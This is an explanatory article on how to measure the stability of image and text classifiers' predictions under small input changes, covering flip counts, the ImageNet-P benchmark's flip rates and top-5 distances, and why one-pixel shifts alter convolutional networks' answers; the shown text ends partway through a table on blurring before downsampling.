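# Measuring how stable a classifier's predictions are under small input changes

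## What a stable prediction is and how changes are counted

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lynx" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Its prediction is stable if it stays the same under a perturbation, which is a small change to the input that should not affect the correct answer, like making a photograph slightly brighter. To measure stability, researchers make perturbed versions of an input, run the classifier on each version and count how often the prediction changes. The count depends on which versions they compare, so two people counting the same predictions can disagree about which of two models is more stable.

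### Scores, rankings and margins

A classifier computes a numerical score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Papers call the raw scores logits. The softmax function usually turns them into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. Sorting the classes from highest to lowest score gives the class ranking. The class at rank 1 is the top prediction, often written top-1, and the margin is the difference between its score and that of the class at rank 2.

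A flip is a change in the top prediction between two versions of an input. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 6.0 for cat, 5.2 for lynx and 1.0 for dog. The top prediction is cat, with a margin of 0.8 over lynx. If a perturbation lowers the cat score by 0.3 and raises the lynx score by 0.4, cat still leads by 5.7 to 5.6. If the cat score drops by 0.5 instead, lynx leads by 5.6 to 5.5 and the prediction flips. Lynx overtakes cat only if it gains more than 0.8 relative to cat, so the prediction would stay the same if both scores fell by 3 points. A swap between lynx and dog below cat would not be a flip either, but it would affect rank correlation, which compares whole rankings.

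Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved the general rule, which holds for any classifier and any perturbation. If Δ stands for the list of score changes, one per class, then a flip implies

margin ≤ |Δ of the winner| + largest |Δ| among the other classes ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole list of changes, the square root of the sum of their squares. The argument for the left half is short. To overtake the winner, a rival has to gain on it by at least the gap that separated them, and no rival was closer than the margin. The factor √2 comes from the most economical way to produce a flip, in which the winner falls and the rival rises by equal amounts. In the example, with dog standing still, changes of −0.3 and +0.4 have a length of 0.5, and √2 times 0.5 is about 0.71. That is less than 0.8, so a flip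 was impossible. (Kalita and Singh count a tie as a flip, a convention that rarely matters with finely graded scores.)

Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on how far the scores move, which is the classifier's sensitivity, and how close the rival's score was to begin with. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) certifies networks with an older version of this argument, which puts the sensitivity into a single number L, an upper bound on how much the scores can move per unit of change in the input. No perturbation smaller than the margin divided by √2 L can then overturn a correct answer, so a larger L certifies a smaller zone around the input. For an ordinarily trained network, the L that Tsuzuku and colleagues could compute was about 40 times the steepest slope they found, so the certified zone was far smaller than it probably needed to be.

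In practice, whether a prediction flips often depends mostly on the margin between the top two scores. Kalita and Singh applied six mild perturbations to images from four datasets and found that the size of the score movement had almost no relation to the margin. The images that flipped were mostly those that already had small margins. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found the same pattern in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, where they left every text unchanged and varied only how the classifier was run, such as the numerical precision or the hardware. When the top two scores were at least 4 points apart, changing the precision or the type of processor produced no flips in 3.65 million comparisons.

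A prediction with a wide margin can still change. Texts of different lengths are usually filled out to a common length with padding. In some of the models that Kasa and colleagues trained, changing the padding gave every real word a new position number, so the network received a different input although the text was the same. This flipped 51 of 46,006 two-class decisions at margins of 4 or more. The scores must have moved a lot in those 51 cases.

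The number of classes matters too, because more classes tend to narrow the gap between the two highest scores. Under the same change of running conditions, the same type of classifier flipped on 2 of 64 film reviews when sorting them into two grades and on 4 or 5 of 64 when sorting them into five, although its scores moved less in the five-grade task. With 64 texts per task, these counts are too small to treat as rates, but they fit the inequality and are a reason not to compare flip counts across tasks as if they measured only sensitivity.

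### Staying the same, staying correct and withstanding an adversary

Much of the literature uses the one word "robustness" for properties that need separate tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave each its own definition. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer to an input x, and y for the correct label. In lightly simplified form, their definitions are:

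- stability (their term is perturbation robustness): the probability that f(perturbed x) = f(x), averaged over the perturbations;
- corruption robustness: the probability that f(corrupted x) = y, averaged over the corruptions, which may be much heavier than perturbations;
- adversarial robustness: the probability that f(x + δ) = y for the worst change δ within a small budget.

The definition of stability does not use the correct label y, so an investigator can measure stability without labelling any photographs. The investigator does need to be confident that the perturbation has not changed what the picture shows. Kalita and Singh checked this by giving 420 images, 360 of them perturbed, to a separate vision-language model that did not see the original labels. The model assigned the original class to all 420.

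The absence of y also means that a stable classifier may be useless. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every input never flips. Tsuzuku and colleagues noted that their own training method tends toward such constant functions if the user demands too much invariance, and Kasa and colleagues saw the problem in an experiment. They repaired the position numbering in fifteen trained models without retraining them. This cut the flips from padding to 1 in 29,463 evaluations, but five of the models had begun to give the same class for every input.

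Less extreme cases are harder to spot. On a set of retinal scans, one of the image networks that Kalita and Singh tested kept its answer in 93% of trials but was right on 62% of the scans. The 93% is slightly inflated because one of the six perturbations, a two-degree rotation, left these tiny images unchanged. Without it, the figure is about 92%, still 30 percentage points above the accuracy.

Conversely, accuracy can hold while individual answers change. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports tests of models that locate the item on a computer screen that an instruction refers to. Changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, or 14.9%. Of these, 378 changed for the worse and 320 for the better, so accuracy fell by a net 58 predictions, too few to distinguish from no change.

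Adversarial robustness differs from the other two in who picks the change. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that noise, blur and poor light occur whatever model is in use, whereas an attacker fits the change to a particular model. A classifier's average over ordinary perturbations can be excellent even when a damaging change lies just outside the ones sampled. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) showed a clear distinction between robustness to random noise and robustness to an adversary for two simple families of classifier, linear and quadratic. When the classes are hard to tell apart, no classifier in these families withstands an adversary, even if its accuracy is good.

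A method meant to improve one property sometimes improves another. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against attacks. Other researchers had already broken the defence, but on a small-image version of the benchmark, the network's predictions flipped 41% less often than those of the same network without it. Neither its resistance to attacks nor its stability under everyday changes could have been inferred from the other.

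### Sequences and the version to compare with

One perturbed version of an input gives only one comparison, so researchers build a perturbation sequence, which is the input followed by a series of altered versions. The steps can be cumulative, with each one altering the previous version, as when a photograph is shifted sideways by one more pixel each time. They can also be independent, with each one altering the original, as when new noise is added to the clean photograph each time.

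The share of compared pairs in which the top prediction differs is the flip probability. The definition leaves open which pairs to compare. Suppose two models, P and Q, classify the same six versions of a picture, the original and five altered ones:

| Version | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | cat | cat | lynx | lynx | lynx | cat |
| Model Q | cat | lynx | cat | lynx | cat | cat |

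One way to count changes is to compare each version with the previous one. P changes its answer between versions 2 and 3 and again between 5 and 6, which makes 2 flips in 5 steps. Q changes at every step except the last, which makes 4 flips in 5 steps, so by this count P is twice as stable. Another way is to compare each altered version with the original. P differs from the original on versions 3, 4 and 5, which is 3 out of 5, while Q differs only on versions 2 and 4, which is 2 out of 5. By this count Q looks more stable, even though both models' predictions are the same as before.

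Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. Comparison with the previous version measures how often the answer changes from one version to the next. This count is fairly low for P, which moved to lynx and stayed there for three versions. Comparison with the original measures how often the answer differs from the original answer, which is less often for Q because it keeps returning to that answer. The two counts can differ much more than they do here. A model that switched to lynx at version 2 and never returned would score 1 in 5 against the previous version and 5 in 5 against the original.

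For a harder test, Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing each version with the one two steps ahead, since the input has then changed more. For P this gives 3 differences in 4 pairs. For Q it gives only 1 in 4, because an answer that alternates at every step matches itself two steps later. Q therefore appears to be the most stable model in the example, even though its prediction changes most often from one version to the next.

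Whether to compare each version with the previous one or with the original depends partly on how the sequence was built. If the steps are independent, a count against the previous version depends on an arbitrary order. If Q's five altered versions had come in the order cat, cat, cat, lynx, lynx, its 4 flips would have fallen to 1, but the count against the original would still be 2. Comparing neighbouring noisy versions also inflates the count, because both carry noise. If each noisy version has an independent 10% chance of turning cat into lynx, 10% of versions will differ from the original, but 18% of neighbouring noisy pairs will differ from each other. In their image benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare noisy versions with the clean original, and use the previous version for cumulative sequences.

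When changes to an input accumulate over several steps, each prediction can be compared with either the previous prediction or the original one, and the choice should depend on the use. The previous prediction is the useful reference for measuring how often labels flicker in a video, and the original is useful for measuring how much an image can be degraded before its label changes.

### What a flip count has to state

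In the example, "40% flips" describes both P measured against the previous version and Q measured against the original. Readers can't interpret a percentage without knowing the reference version, among other facts.

A report should first state the perturbation and its size. The distance between two images in pixel values is a poor guide to a perturbation's effect on a classifier. Kalita and Singh measured both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. JPEG compression changed the pixel values about half as much as brightening the images by a tenth, yet it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightening. A report should therefore give the setting used, such as a compression quality of 75 or a brightness factor of 1.1, as well as any distance. It should also confirm that the perturbation did something, since the two-degree rotation of the retinal scans did not.

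The number of steps matters because cumulative steps carry the input further from the original, and because more versions mean more chances for the prediction to flip. How much this affects the result depends on whether flips are averaged over versions or over images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of vision-language models, reports both, comparing each answer with the one for the original image. Its instance flip rate is the share of all perturbed versions on which the answer differs. Its image vulnerability is the share of images with at least one version on which the answer differs. If ten images have six perturbed versions each and the answer flips on 6 of the 60 versions, the instance flip rate is 10%. The image vulnerability is also 10% if all six flips fall on one image, but 60% if they fall on six different images.

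Adding more versions of each image widens the gap between the instance flip rate and the share of images with at least one flip. If every version had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the instance flip rate would stay near 5% for any number of versions, while the expected share of images with at least one flip would be about 26% with six versions and 79% with thirty.

Kasa and colleagues use "flip rate" to mean the share of predictions that change, as does *GUI-Perturbed*. In ImageNet-P, it means a model's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network. A flip rate of 58% there means that the model's flip probability is 58% of AlexNet's, not that 58% of its predictions changed.

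## ImageNet-P: flip rates and top-5 distances on image sequences

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P so that researchers could all measure stability with the same pictures and formulas. The pictures come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was the usual test for image classifiers in the 2010s. ImageNet-P counts changed answers, while its companion benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity and counts wrong answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran the same networks on both, and some did better on one than on the other.

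### How the sequences are made

ImageNet-P contains one sequence per type of perturbation for each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers keep out of training. Each sequence begins with the unaltered photograph and has more than 30 frames. Two of the ten types add noise. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a picture taken in poor light, and shot noise imitates the unevenness caused by light arriving in discrete units. Two more imitate the blur from a moving camera (motion blur) and from a camera moving quickly towards the object (zoom blur). One type adds snow, and another adds brightness. The other four shift the picture (translation), turn it (rotation), change the viewpoint slightly (tilt) and change the size (scale).

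The steps are independent for the two noise types and cumulative for the other eight. Each change is small, such as a shift of one pixel, so the later frames still clearly show the same thing.

Each photograph has more than 30 frames per perturbation type, so a full test takes a lot of computing. Hendrycks and Dietterich kept to ten types partly for that reason. They distribute the sequences as MP4 video files.

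A network trained on the benchmark's ten perturbations may score well without being stable under others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and ask researchers to declare it. They allow ordinary techniques such as random cropping, although a crop shifts the picture much as a translation does. Researchers can tune their methods before the final test on four other perturbations: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and shear.

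### From flip probability to mean flip rate

Take one type of perturbation, with m sequences of n frames each, and call the frames of a sequence x₁ to xₙ. Let D(a, b) be 1 if the classifier's top predictions for frames a and b differ, and 0 if they agree. For cumulative sequences, the flip probability FP is

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) × the sum of D(xⱼ, xⱼ₋₁) over all sequences and all j from 2 to n.

For noise sequences it is

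FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) × the sum of D(xⱼ, x₁) over all sequences and all j from 2 to n.

The formulas differ only in the reference frame, and each sequence of n frames gives n − 1 comparisons.

Some perturbations cause far more flips than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's flip probability on each perturbation type by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same type. The result is the flip rate (FR), which papers usually multiply by 100. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the ten flip rates. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a lower score means a more stable model.

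AlexNet's flip probability on scale sequences is 23.53%, so it changes its answer on almost one step in four. ResNet-50 has a flip rate of 48 on the same sequences, so its flip probability is about 0.48 × 23.53%, or 11.3%. ResNet-18 has a flip rate of 66, which gives 15.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 15.6%, and the difference comes from rounding the flip rate. Over a 30-step sequence, ResNet-18 therefore changes its answer between four and five times on average, although it may change constantly on some photographs and never on others.

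The table gives AlexNet's flip probabilities and three other networks' flip rates. The mean in AlexNet's column is a plain average of the ten values.

| Perturbation | AlexNet, flip probability | VGG-19, flip rate | ResNet-18, flip rate | ResNet-50, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65% | 75 | 74 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 30.06% | 76 | 73 | 58 |
| Motion blur | 9.30% | 82 | 75 | 64 |
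| Zoom blur | 5.94% | 84 | 85 | 72 |
| Snow | 11.93% | 73 | 75 | 63 |
| Brightness | 4.89% | 74 | 78 | 62 |
| Translation | 11.01% | 41 | 63 | 44 |
| Rotation | 13.10% | 54 | 66 | 52 |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 60 | 73 | 57 |
| Scale | 23.53% | 49 | 66 | 48 |
| Mean | 14.05% | 66.9 | 72.8 | 58.0 |

Dividing each flip probability by AlexNet's value gives all ten types equal weight in the average, with AlexNet at 100 on each. In a plain average of flip probabilities, the two noise types and scale would dominate, since they account for 55% of AlexNet's total. After the division, a flip on an easy type raises the mean flip rate more than a flip on a hard one. Cutting brightness flips by one percentage point lowers the mean by about 2 points, while the same cut in shot-noise flips lowers it by about a third of a point.

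This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the benchmark had only shot noise and brightness. Model A flips on 15% of shot-noise comparisons and 4.9% of brightness comparisons, and model B on 24% and 2.4%. A flips less on average, at about 10% against B's 13%. But A's normalized flip rates are 50 and 100, with a mean of 75, while B's are 80 and 49, with a mean of 64.5, so B has the better score. Whether this ranking is fair depends on how often each perturbation occurs in use. Equal weights are a neutral choice when those frequencies are unknown, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often a deployed classifier will change its answer.

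ImageNet-C also divides by AlexNet's errors, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would work there. That holds for a single type, where a different baseline rescales every model's score by the same factor. It doesn't quite hold for the average, because the weight of each type depends on how well the baseline does on it. The division also hides the absolute flip rate. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58 doesn't show how often its predictions flip unless AlexNet's ten values are also known. Using those values, ResNet-50's plain average works out at about 7.9%.

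### The top-5 distance

Many applications show several suggestions instead of one, and a user may notice if the list reshuffles itself whenever the picture moves slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a measure of how much the five highest-ranked classes change between two frames. For each class in the first frame's top five, they count how many ranks it has moved, and they stop counting once it has left the top five. If σ(i) is the new rank of the class that had rank i, their formula comes to

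d = the sum of |i − min(σ(i), 6)| for i from 1 to 5.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" writes the top-5 distance as a double sum that counts the ranks one at a time, which gives the same result. Taking the smaller of σ(i) and 6 treats every rank outside the top five as rank 6, so a class adds the same amount whether it drops to 7th place or 700th. Most of the cases below are examples from that paper.

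| Change between the two frames | Distance |
|---|---|
| The top five stay the same | 0 |
| The 5th and 6th classes swap places | 1 |
| The 5th class drops to 7th place, and the 6th and 7th move up | 1 |
| The 1st and 2nd classes swap places | 2 |
| The 1st class drops to 3rd place, and the 2nd and 3rd move up | 4 |
| A class from outside takes 1st place and pushes the others down by one | 5 |
| The top five reverse their order | 12 |
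| Five other classes replace the whole top five | 15 |

The reversal gives 12 because the five classes move by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 ranks. The measure isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because it depends on which frame comes first. If a class from outside the top five moves into first place and the original five each drop one rank, the total is 5. With the frames swapped, the total is 9, because the leading class drops out of the top five, which adds 5, and the other four each move up one rank, which adds 4.

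Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network by averaging d over the same pairs of frames as for the flip probability, dividing by AlexNet's average for the same perturbation, and taking the mean over the ten perturbation types. They call the result the mean top-5 distance, or mT5D. AlexNet's averages range from 1.19 for brightness to 5.76 for shot noise, so shot noise typically changes AlexNet's top five about as much as three swaps of neighbouring classes would. For the scale perturbation, ResNet-18 averages 3.6 and AlexNet 4.48, so ResNet-18's score for that perturbation is 80%.

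A flip always adds at least 2 to the distance, but the distance can be large without a flip. If the top class stays first and four new classes replace the other four, the distance is 10. The measure also weights all five places equally, so a swap between 4th and 5th counts as much as a swap between 1st and 2nd. For researchers who care more about the upper ranks, Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest an alternative that gives rank i the weight wᵢ = 1/i. It sums wᵢ × |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all 1,000 classes, where j is the new rank of the class that was at rank i. A swap of 1st and 2nd then scores 0.75, and a swap of 4th and 5th only 0.0225. Rank correlations such as Spearman's coefficient, covered in a later section, also compare complete rankings.

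### Why the measures leave out probabilities

Neither measure uses a network's probabilities. A fall in the top class's probability from 99% to 51% doesn't affect the flip count, but it would affect a measure based on probabilities. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against such a measure because networks differ in calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on about 80% of the pictures where it gives its top class a probability of 80%. Many networks are overconfident, some much more than others.

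A stability measure based on probabilities can differ greatly between two networks that always rank the classes identically. Suppose a network has two classes and a perturbation halves the margin between their scores from 1 to 0.5. The softmax function converts these margins into probabilities of 73% and 62% for the top class, a fall of 11 percentage points. If a second network computes the same scores multiplied by ten, its margin falls from 10 to 5, but its probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, so it would appear far more stable. Flip counts and top-5 distances are the same for both networks, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

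Later measurements suggest that the worry was justified. Wang and colleagues computed the calibration error of 24 networks on ImageNet-C by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The ratio of each network's error to AlexNet's ranged from 0.67 for EdgeNeXt-S, a small network, to 2.28 for VOLO-D5, a large one. Even within one family, the ratio was 0.90 for DenseNet-121 and 1.40 for DenseNet-161. VOLO-D5, the worst calibrated of the 24 networks, also had the lowest mean flip rate.

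The argument applies to comparisons between networks. For a single network followed through a sequence, probabilities or margins can still be useful, for instance by showing that a prediction is close to flipping.

### Results for the networks of the 2010s

The next table lists the two stability scores alongside the error on clean photographs and the mean corruption error, which is ImageNet-C's summary score. The mean corruption error is calculated by dividing a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averaging the results, so AlexNet again scores 100. Lower is better in every column.

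| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Mean flip rate | Mean top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
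| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 56.4 | 76.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

More accurate networks tend to have lower flip rates, but not always. SqueezeNet, which has very few parameters, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet but less stable, mainly because its flip rates on the two noise types are 147 and 140. DenseNet-121 and the batch-normalized VGG-19 have almost the same error on clean images, yet their mean flip rates differ by nearly 9 points. Within the DenseNet family, the larger network is both more accurate and more stable.

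VGG-19 has a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18, but ResNet-18 does better on corrupted images, with a mean corruption error of 84.7 against 88.9 for VGG-19. Hendrycks and Dietterich take comparisons like this as evidence that corruption robustness and perturbation robustness are distinct. On the six perturbation types that add noise, blur, snow or brightness, the two networks have nearly equal flip rates, averaging 77.3 for VGG-19 and 76.7 for ResNet-18. VGG-19's whole lead comes from the four types that move the picture, where it averages 51 and ResNet-18 averages 67. None of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C shifts, turns or resizes the whole picture. The two benchmarks may therefore rank these networks differently more because they contain different changes than because one counts errors and the other counts flips.

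Batch normalization keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range during training. Adding it to VGG-19 lowered the mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1 but raised the mean top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that it made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations, which is true only of the top-5 distance. Batch normalization improved both measures for noise and motion blur but worsened both for translation, rotation, scale and zoom blur. For translation, the flip rate rose from 41 to 45 and the top-5 distance from 53 to 61. On corrupted images, batch normalization reduced the mean corruption error from 88.9 to 81.6.

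Two other experiments show more clearly that corruption robustness can improve without prediction stability, and vice versa. Networks that process a picture at several resolutions in parallel had mean corruption errors of 73.3 and 73.6, against 76.7 for ResNet-50, but no noticeable advantage on ImageNet-P. Stability training teaches a network to give a noisy picture the same class probabilities as the clean one. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tried it on ResNet-50 with several settings, the mean flip rate fell only from 58 to 57, and the mean corruption error got worse with every setting.

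For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corruption raised each network's error, by subtracting its error on clean images. By that measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, which suggests that its better results on corrupted images came mostly from its higher accuracy on clean ones. They found no natural equivalent for flips. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input never flips on an unperturbed image, so there is no baseline to subtract.

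### Scores of later networks

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram photographs with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. One had the same architecture as a network trained on ImageNet alone, so the difference between the two comes from the training data. The mean flip rate was 46.1 with ImageNet alone and 38.8 with the Instagram photographs. It was lower still for wider networks trained on the same photographs, at 27.8 for the largest. The mean top-5 distance fell from 70.5 to 58.2 with the new data and to 52.9 with the largest network. The distance barely changed among the three widest networks, although their flip rates kept falling.

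These networks were still easy to attack. Orhan adjusted the pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's error. After 10 steps the largest network classified 29.7% of the images correctly, and after 50 steps almost none.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, reached a mean flip rate of 12.2. They used a teacher network to label 300 million unlabelled images, then trained a student network to reproduce those labels while they altered its input images and randomly disabled parts of the student. They then used the student as the new teacher and repeated the process. The same architecture without this training scored 23.7, so most of the advantage over older networks came with the architecture and the rest with the training. Some of the alterations shifted the image, and the student had to keep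 the teacher's label despite the shift. Because the method trains directly for the consistency that ImageNet-P tests, the score may overstate how stable the network would be under changes less like those in its training.

Image size also affects the score. ImageNet-P comes in a standard edition of 224 by 224 pixels and a larger one of 299 by 299. Xie and colleagues' network scored 14.2 on the smaller images and 12.2 on the larger ones, while the version without the special training scored 27.2 and 23.7. Xie and colleagues list the largest Instagram-trained network at the smaller size, so its score of 27.8 should be compared with 14.2. Their table also lists a network that smooths its internal signals before shrinking them, an idea covered in the next section. It scored 51.2, compared with 58.0 for ResNet-50.

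Wang and colleagues later tested several dozen networks with the same procedure. Their ImageNet-P column evidently holds mean flip rates, although they label it "mFP", which suggests a plain flip probability. They use AlexNet as the baseline, and their DenseNet-161 scores, 46.88 in this column and 69.52 for top-5 distance, match the 46.9 and 69.5 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported. BEiTv2-L, a transformer with 304 million parameters that was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, had the lowest flip rate, 14.53, and a mean top-5 distance of 38.12.

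Model size predicts these scores poorly. EdgeNeXt-B, with 18.5 million parameters, and MViTv2-L, with 218 million, both have a mean flip rate of 23.64. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate a much larger network scored 33.41, while a model with that larger architecture and ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.44.

In this later set too, a better flip rate can come with a worse top-5 distance. A ResNet-50 with 80.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.1% for the original, has a mean flip rate of 48.1, about 10 points better than the original's. Its mean top-5 distance is 95.43, about 17 points worse and close to AlexNet's. From the smallest to the largest MaxViT transformer tested, the mean flip rate falls from 27.05 to 24.61, while the mean top-5 distance rises from 76.57 to 85.13. Label smoothing, a common training technique, may partly explain this. It gives every wrong class the same small target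 probability, so training does little to separate the second-ranked class from the fifth. The top class would then keep a comfortable margin while tiny input changes reorder the classes below it. If so, the reordering matters mainly to people who display five suggestions rather than using only the first.

As networks improve, the standard test produces fewer flips. A mean flip rate of 12.2, if spread evenly over the ten types, would correspond to flips in about 1.7% of comparisons. For a harder test, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply code that compares frames two steps apart. Skipping a frame makes no difference in noise sequences, where every frame is equally far from the clean photograph, so for those they supply versions with stronger noise. The harder test requires recomputing AlexNet's flip probabilities under the same conditions, and the resulting scores are not comparable with the ones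 above.

No one seems to have published mean flip rates for the leading vision models of 2025 and 2026, so the available figures cover only earlier networks. Research on training methods kept the benchmark in use for some time. *PixMix* (2021), which mixes fractals and other intricate pictures into the training images, used ImageNet-P to test whether predictions stay consistent. Kalita and Singh still cite it in 2026 as the benchmark for flips along a sequence, but both they and *Same Answer, Different Representations* report flips as plain percentages. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures accuracy on each perturbed image instead of flips.

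## One-pixel shifts and neighbouring video frames

Tests from 2018 and 2019 showed that shifting an image often changes a convolutional network's prediction. Many researchers had assumed that the prediction would stay the same. These networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so a shifted object should produce the same responses in a shifted place. For the same reason, translation seems as if it should be the easiest of the ten perturbation types in ImageNet-P. The explanation for the changed predictions led to a small design change that also reduces other kinds of flip.

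### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel, and compared the top predictions. They used six trained networks from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch. Such networks expect an input of a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves several ways to make a one-pixel change:

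- cut a random square out of the photograph, scale it to the input size, and move the square by one pixel diagonally;
- shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black background, and move it by one pixel;
- do the same, but fill the background with colours averaged from nearby pixels;
- leave the small photograph in place on the black background and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

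Besides the flip probability, they measured the average change in the probability of the first version's top class. A flip between two nearly tied classes would barely change this measure, so it helps to show whether near ties explain the flips. The table gives both measures for the first two methods and leaves out the sixth network, InceptionResNetV2.

| Network and library | Flips, crop | Flips, black background | Probability change, crop | Probability change, black background |
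|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% | 2.7 points | 3 points |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 4.0 points | 8.6 points |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% | 5.8 points | 9.3 points |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 4.5 points | 7.9 points |

In the best-known result, a one-pixel shift changes the prediction for up to 30% of images, but those images are small photographs placed on a background. With ordinary crops, the prediction changes for 5% to 14% of images. Both results are averages over shifts that Azulay and Weiss fixed in advance, without searching for ones that would fool the network. On crops, the rates for two versions of ResNet50 differ by a factor of two despite their shared design, so the details of training and software matter too.

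One objection is that the networks had never trained on small photographs with black borders. Azulay and Weiss agree, and use this to help explain the result. Training on random crops of each photograph should teach networks to ignore shifts, but a network can do well in training by ignoring shifts only in pictures that resemble the training set. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the embedded photograph from about 100 pixels to about 220, close to the size the networks were trained on, the flip probability fell from roughly 30% to 10% for the more modern networks.

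They also found the pattern using crops without borders. They measured how typical each photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using ResNet50's internal features. The flip probability was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical. ImageNet has many typical photographs because photographers tend to centre their subject. Most of its Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups of a centred face. Unusual photographs probably also have narrower margins, since one network's confidence in a photograph predicted other networks' stability on it, though less well than typicality did.

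### Why a shift changes the features

When a convolutional layer computes a response at every position, moving the picture by one pixel moves the map of responses by one pixel, and the average over the map stays the same apart from effects at the edges. Networks such as ResNet50 use this kind of average as the input to their final classification step.

This instability comes from downsampling. To save computation, networks repeatedly shrink their response maps, often by keeping only every second position, which is called a stride of 2. After a one-pixel shift, the network keeps the values it would otherwise have dropped. Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, this does no harm if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the map. Any finer detail appears in the samples as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing, which also makes wheels appear to turn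 backwards in films.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates this with a row of eight numbers and max pooling, a common form of downsampling that takes the largest value in each small window. In the table, the windows are two positions wide and the row wraps around at the end.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
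| Larger of each neighbouring pair, at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value (stride 2) | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

Up to the second step, the two columns hold the same numbers, shifted by one place. Keeping every second value then selects different numbers from each column, and the average doubles even though the content has only moved. A later layer that uses this average will compute different scores, and the prediction flips if the change in scores exceeds the margin.

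Moving the input by two positions would realign the windows and give the original values, shifted by one place. Each further downsampling step makes such shifts rarer. After five steps with a stride of 2, for example, the grid realigns only when the picture moves by a multiple of 32 pixels. For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss put the combined downsampling factor at 60 in each direction, so exact stability would hold for only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts.

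Two of their experiments support this explanation. In the first, they trained classifiers on the outputs of successive layers of a network. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions from the early layers, and the share rose in deeper layers. In the second, they trained a network without downsampling on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was around 80%, about the same as that of a similar network with downsampling, and a shift never changed its output. Leaving out downsampling would take too much computation for larger pictures.

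### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes the detail that the samples can't represent. Early networks did something similar by averaging neighbouring values, but max pooling replaced averaging because it gave better accuracy. Zhang noticed that blurring can be combined with max pooling. Max pooling takes the maximum at every position and then drops some of the positions, so the blur can be applied between these two steps.

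In the example, a blur three positions wide replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour:

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one |
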